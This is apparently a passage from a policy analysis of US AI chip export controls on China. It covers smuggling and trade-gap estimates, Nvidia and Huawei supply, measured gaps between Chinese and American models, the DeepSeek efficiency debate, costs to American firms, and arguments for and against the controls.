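ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS but counted every chip as an H100, whereas CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s. For 2024 and 2025 together, Epoch AI's count of chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total computing power is 47% higher, mainly because Epoch AI thinks that smugglers dealt in more of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips in 2025. New evidence can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's simulated figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment.

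Trade statistics provide a partial test that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Epoch AI notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may be legitimate, such as servers without AI chips that were shipped through Malaysia from elsewhere. But if most of it is smuggling, this route alone accounts for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate, and the low end of the range looks unlikely.

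### What 2026 has added

According to one forecast, China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 700,000–800,000 H100-equivalents. About 60% of that total would be legally imported H200s, which implies well over 400,000 of them, and about 25% would be Huawei chips.

Most of the H200s did not reach China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and has since stopped shipping them. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, which is consistent with Reuters' report that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

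Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. At the same price they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter, so the number may be too high or Nvidia may have recorded the sales in another quarter. If the number is right and Beijing lets the chips in, they will add a third to the stock that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

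Huawei has probably done much better than the forecast. A quarter of 700,000–800,000 is at most 200,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 in 2026. The forecast of the total could therefore turn out roughly right, or a little low, even though it got the share from each source wrong.

### What China would have had

Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have without export controls, but its purchases of H20s allow a rough estimate. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which together had the computing power of 224,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, the same money would have bought about 600,000 H100s, or 2.7 times as much computing power. If the companies had instead bought one H100 for every H20, they would have had 1.5 million H100s. By this estimate, the 2023 limits kept between 380,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents from China before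 April 2025, when US officials restricted the H20 as well.

The net loss is smaller, because companies would have smuggled and rented less if they could have bought H100s freely. The limits also did much less to hold back companies that mainly run models for users, because the H20's fast memory suits that work.

After April 2025 the calculation becomes guesswork. Without the controls, Chinese companies would certainly have bought newer Nvidia chips, and Huawei might have sold fewer of its own. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, put its share at 50%. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least nominally.

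Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't isolate their effect. BIS introduced the broad controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Demand for AI chips, state support for Chinese chipmakers and research spending all rose sharply in the years that followed. Some of the increase was a response to the controls, and some would have happened anyway. No other country makes a good comparison either, because none combines China's size, its industrial policy and unrestricted access to American chips.

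### How far behind Chinese models are

Officials care about computing power mainly because of what developers do with it, so many people judge the controls by comparing the best American and Chinese models. On the index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, American developers have made every leading model since 2023. Through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

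The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a similar gap in 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and concluded that it was about eight months behind. CAISI assumes that the chance of a model solving a task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. It works out both from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

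The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was only about two months behind. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96% in one mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on, so its estimate of the gap is the better guide. However, CAISI has an interest in the answer because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls.

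Other measurements in 2026 show a smaller gap. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), tested models on cyber-attack skills and found that recent Chinese open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

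| Comparison | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills, most of 2025 | Clark | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills, mid-2026 | Clark | 4–7 months |

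Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of web-page coding. Ranking first in one kind of coding is weak evidence that Kimi K3 matches those models overall. CAISI's preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3 estimated its cyber skills from a single test with 41 tasks, so that estimate is very uncertain.

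Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months as proof that technological leads don't last. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. If the two figures are comparable, the gap stopped shrinking. Percentages are hard to interpret, though, because models that score almost the same on an easy test can be far apart on a hard one.

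Even a gap measured in months depends on release dates, because developers release models in steps, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a Chinese model released in December ranks between American models from March and July. It is nine months behind the weaker one and five months behind the stronger one. Fitting a smooth line to each country's results avoids choosing between the two comparisons, but one new model can still shift the line.

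All these gaps are much smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. If a model's ability depended only on computing power, and the leaders' supply grew 2.5-fold a year, a developer with a tenth as much would be two and a half years behind, but Chinese developers are four to eight months behind. They must be making up most of the difference in other ways, such as more efficient training, published American research or distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers.

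Computing power also limits how many people can use a model and for what. Casual users need little of it. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million people who send a few short queries a day use only about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Companies that run AI agents all day need far more. Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Lower prices and weaker demand from Chinese businesses explain part of the gap, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of scarce chips.

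### What Chinese developers say, and the argument over DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. Other companies' plans suggest that they were short of advanced chips too. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve users with Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

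Chinese commentators have also become more open about the shortage. In November 2026 the state-owned *Global Times* quoted the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who expected the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last "for quite some time" and blamed the cost of large training clusters. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) adds that companies that had planned to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans. The admission is more credible because state media have little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy. Xiang also argued that China could match or beat the United States in making AI cheap and widely available.

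Both sides cite DeepSeek as evidence. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed nearly as well as the leading American models, although its final training run took only 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. Critics of the controls conclude that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies responded to the chip restrictions by focusing on "good enough" open models.

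Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on American chips that could legally be sold to China until October 2023. The dates and numbers support this. Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s in the year Nvidia could sell them. In a single day, those chips could together supply as many chip-hours as V3's final training run used. The run therefore didn't test whether a Chinese company could build a strong model without American hardware.

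The final training run is also only part of the cost, because developers first try many designs that fail. ChinaTalk multiplied DeepSeek's figure by 1.5 in its own estimate, arguing that Chinese developers have reasons to understate how many chips they use.

None of this disproves the argument about efficiency. DeepSeek adapted its software to the H800's slower links, and CAISI found that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American developers can use them on larger clusters. A better test would be whether a Chinese company can train a leading model entirely on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. They date the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips to January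 2024.

### Costs to American companies

The costs at home are easier to study, because some American companies lost customers to the controls and others didn't. In 2024 Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the two groups. When a supplier's Chinese customer came under US export controls, the supplier became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target. The researchers found no sign that affected suppliers moved their business to customers at home or in friendly countries. These suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

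This design is stronger than a comparison of sales before and after the controls, because general changes in the economy affect both groups of companies. However, it covers many products besides AI hardware, and share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. It also measures only costs, and a government could accept a $130 billion loss if it thought the security benefit was larger.

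For AI hardware, a seller's loss from export controls depends on whether it has other customers. Nvidia warned that the 2025 restriction on its H20 chip would cost it $5.5 billion, but while advanced chips are scarce, it can usually sell them elsewhere. Toolmakers depend more on Chinese customers. Stockpiling kept their Chinese sales high until 2024, so any damage to their research budgets is more likely to appear now that Chinese factories are buying less.

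China also retaliated. CSIS lists China's 2023 ban on using products from the memory maker Micron in key infrastructure, and the failure of Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of an Israeli chipmaker after Chinese regulators withheld approval. Beijing might have taken some of these steps without the controls, but the controls gave it more reason to.

### Delay and denial

A control denies an item if the target cannot get it for as long as it matters, and only delays the target if it eventually gets the item, but later or at greater cost. Blablová and Rahman argue that the controls on chips and tools have caused delay. They expected Chinese companies to keep training advanced models, at a higher cost, and to stay at least one generation behind in hardware for the rest of the decade.

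The value of a delay depends on the aim. A constant delay may be enough if officials want to keep a lead over China, but if they want to prevent a particular dangerous ability, a delay only gives them time to prepare for it.

Delays also make it easy to judge a control too early. Huawei's stockpile of HBM hid most of the effect of the December 2024 control throughout 2025, so an observer that year could reasonably have called the control a failure. Controls on chipmaking tools take even longer to show results, because factories keep the machines they have. An observer can also call a control a success too early. CSIS noted in its early assessment that the memory maker YMTC was laying off a tenth of its staff and that SMIC had warned of delays at a new plant, but both companies later recovered and expanded.

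There is a similar lag between chips and the models trained on them. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it fourteen months after the United States banned exports of the chip to China. Chinese companies trained their 2026 models partly on chips they had bought or rented before the latest restrictions. The November 2026 rule on rented computing will probably not visibly affect new models before the second half of 2027.

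### The case for and against the controls

Supporters of the controls can point first to China's lag in hardware. Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. The think tank IFP says Huawei cannot produce AI chips at scale because of the controls on chipmaking tools. It adds that Beijing would protect Huawei's home market whether or not Nvidia could sell there, and events in 2026 support this.

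Their best argument is that China got its computing power mostly through gaps in US rules or failures to enforce them, and very little of it from Chinese factories that had overcome the controls. Slightly more than half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate came from legal purchases and rented chips, which US rules generally allowed at the time. Much of the remainder came from smuggling and from the dies that TSMC made for front companies.

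Critics can answer that any real control has gaps and should be judged by its results. After four years of broad restrictions, Chinese developers are still only months behind and release free models that anyone can download. China has enough computing power for a serious military programme, even if it can't match American companies. The controls have also pushed Chinese buyers towards Huawei, and Beijing is now turning down chips that Washington is willing to sell. If Chinese factories learn to make enough HBM and good lithography machines, the United States will have lost both the market and its influence over the buyers.

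The critics have their strongest case if the controls were meant to keep Chinese models well behind within a few years. The supporters have better evidence on the quantity of computing power, which matters more as companies use AI for longer and more complex work. Each side can explain the other's main evidence. Supporters attribute the small gap between models to old stocks, rented chips and distillation, while critics attribute the shortage of chips to Chinese investment still being at an early stage.

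The next two years should help separate these explanations. Stockpiled memory is running out, the United States has restricted rented chips, and American developers are trying to stop distillation. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may reach nine months as a result. That would be only a month more than CAISI measured in April 2026, and well within the range since 2023. A gap of a year or more lasting several releases would be much better evidence that the controls were slowing Chinese developers. If the gap stays near four months through 2028 while China's share of the world's computing power falls, computing power matters less to the quality of the best models than policymakers assume.
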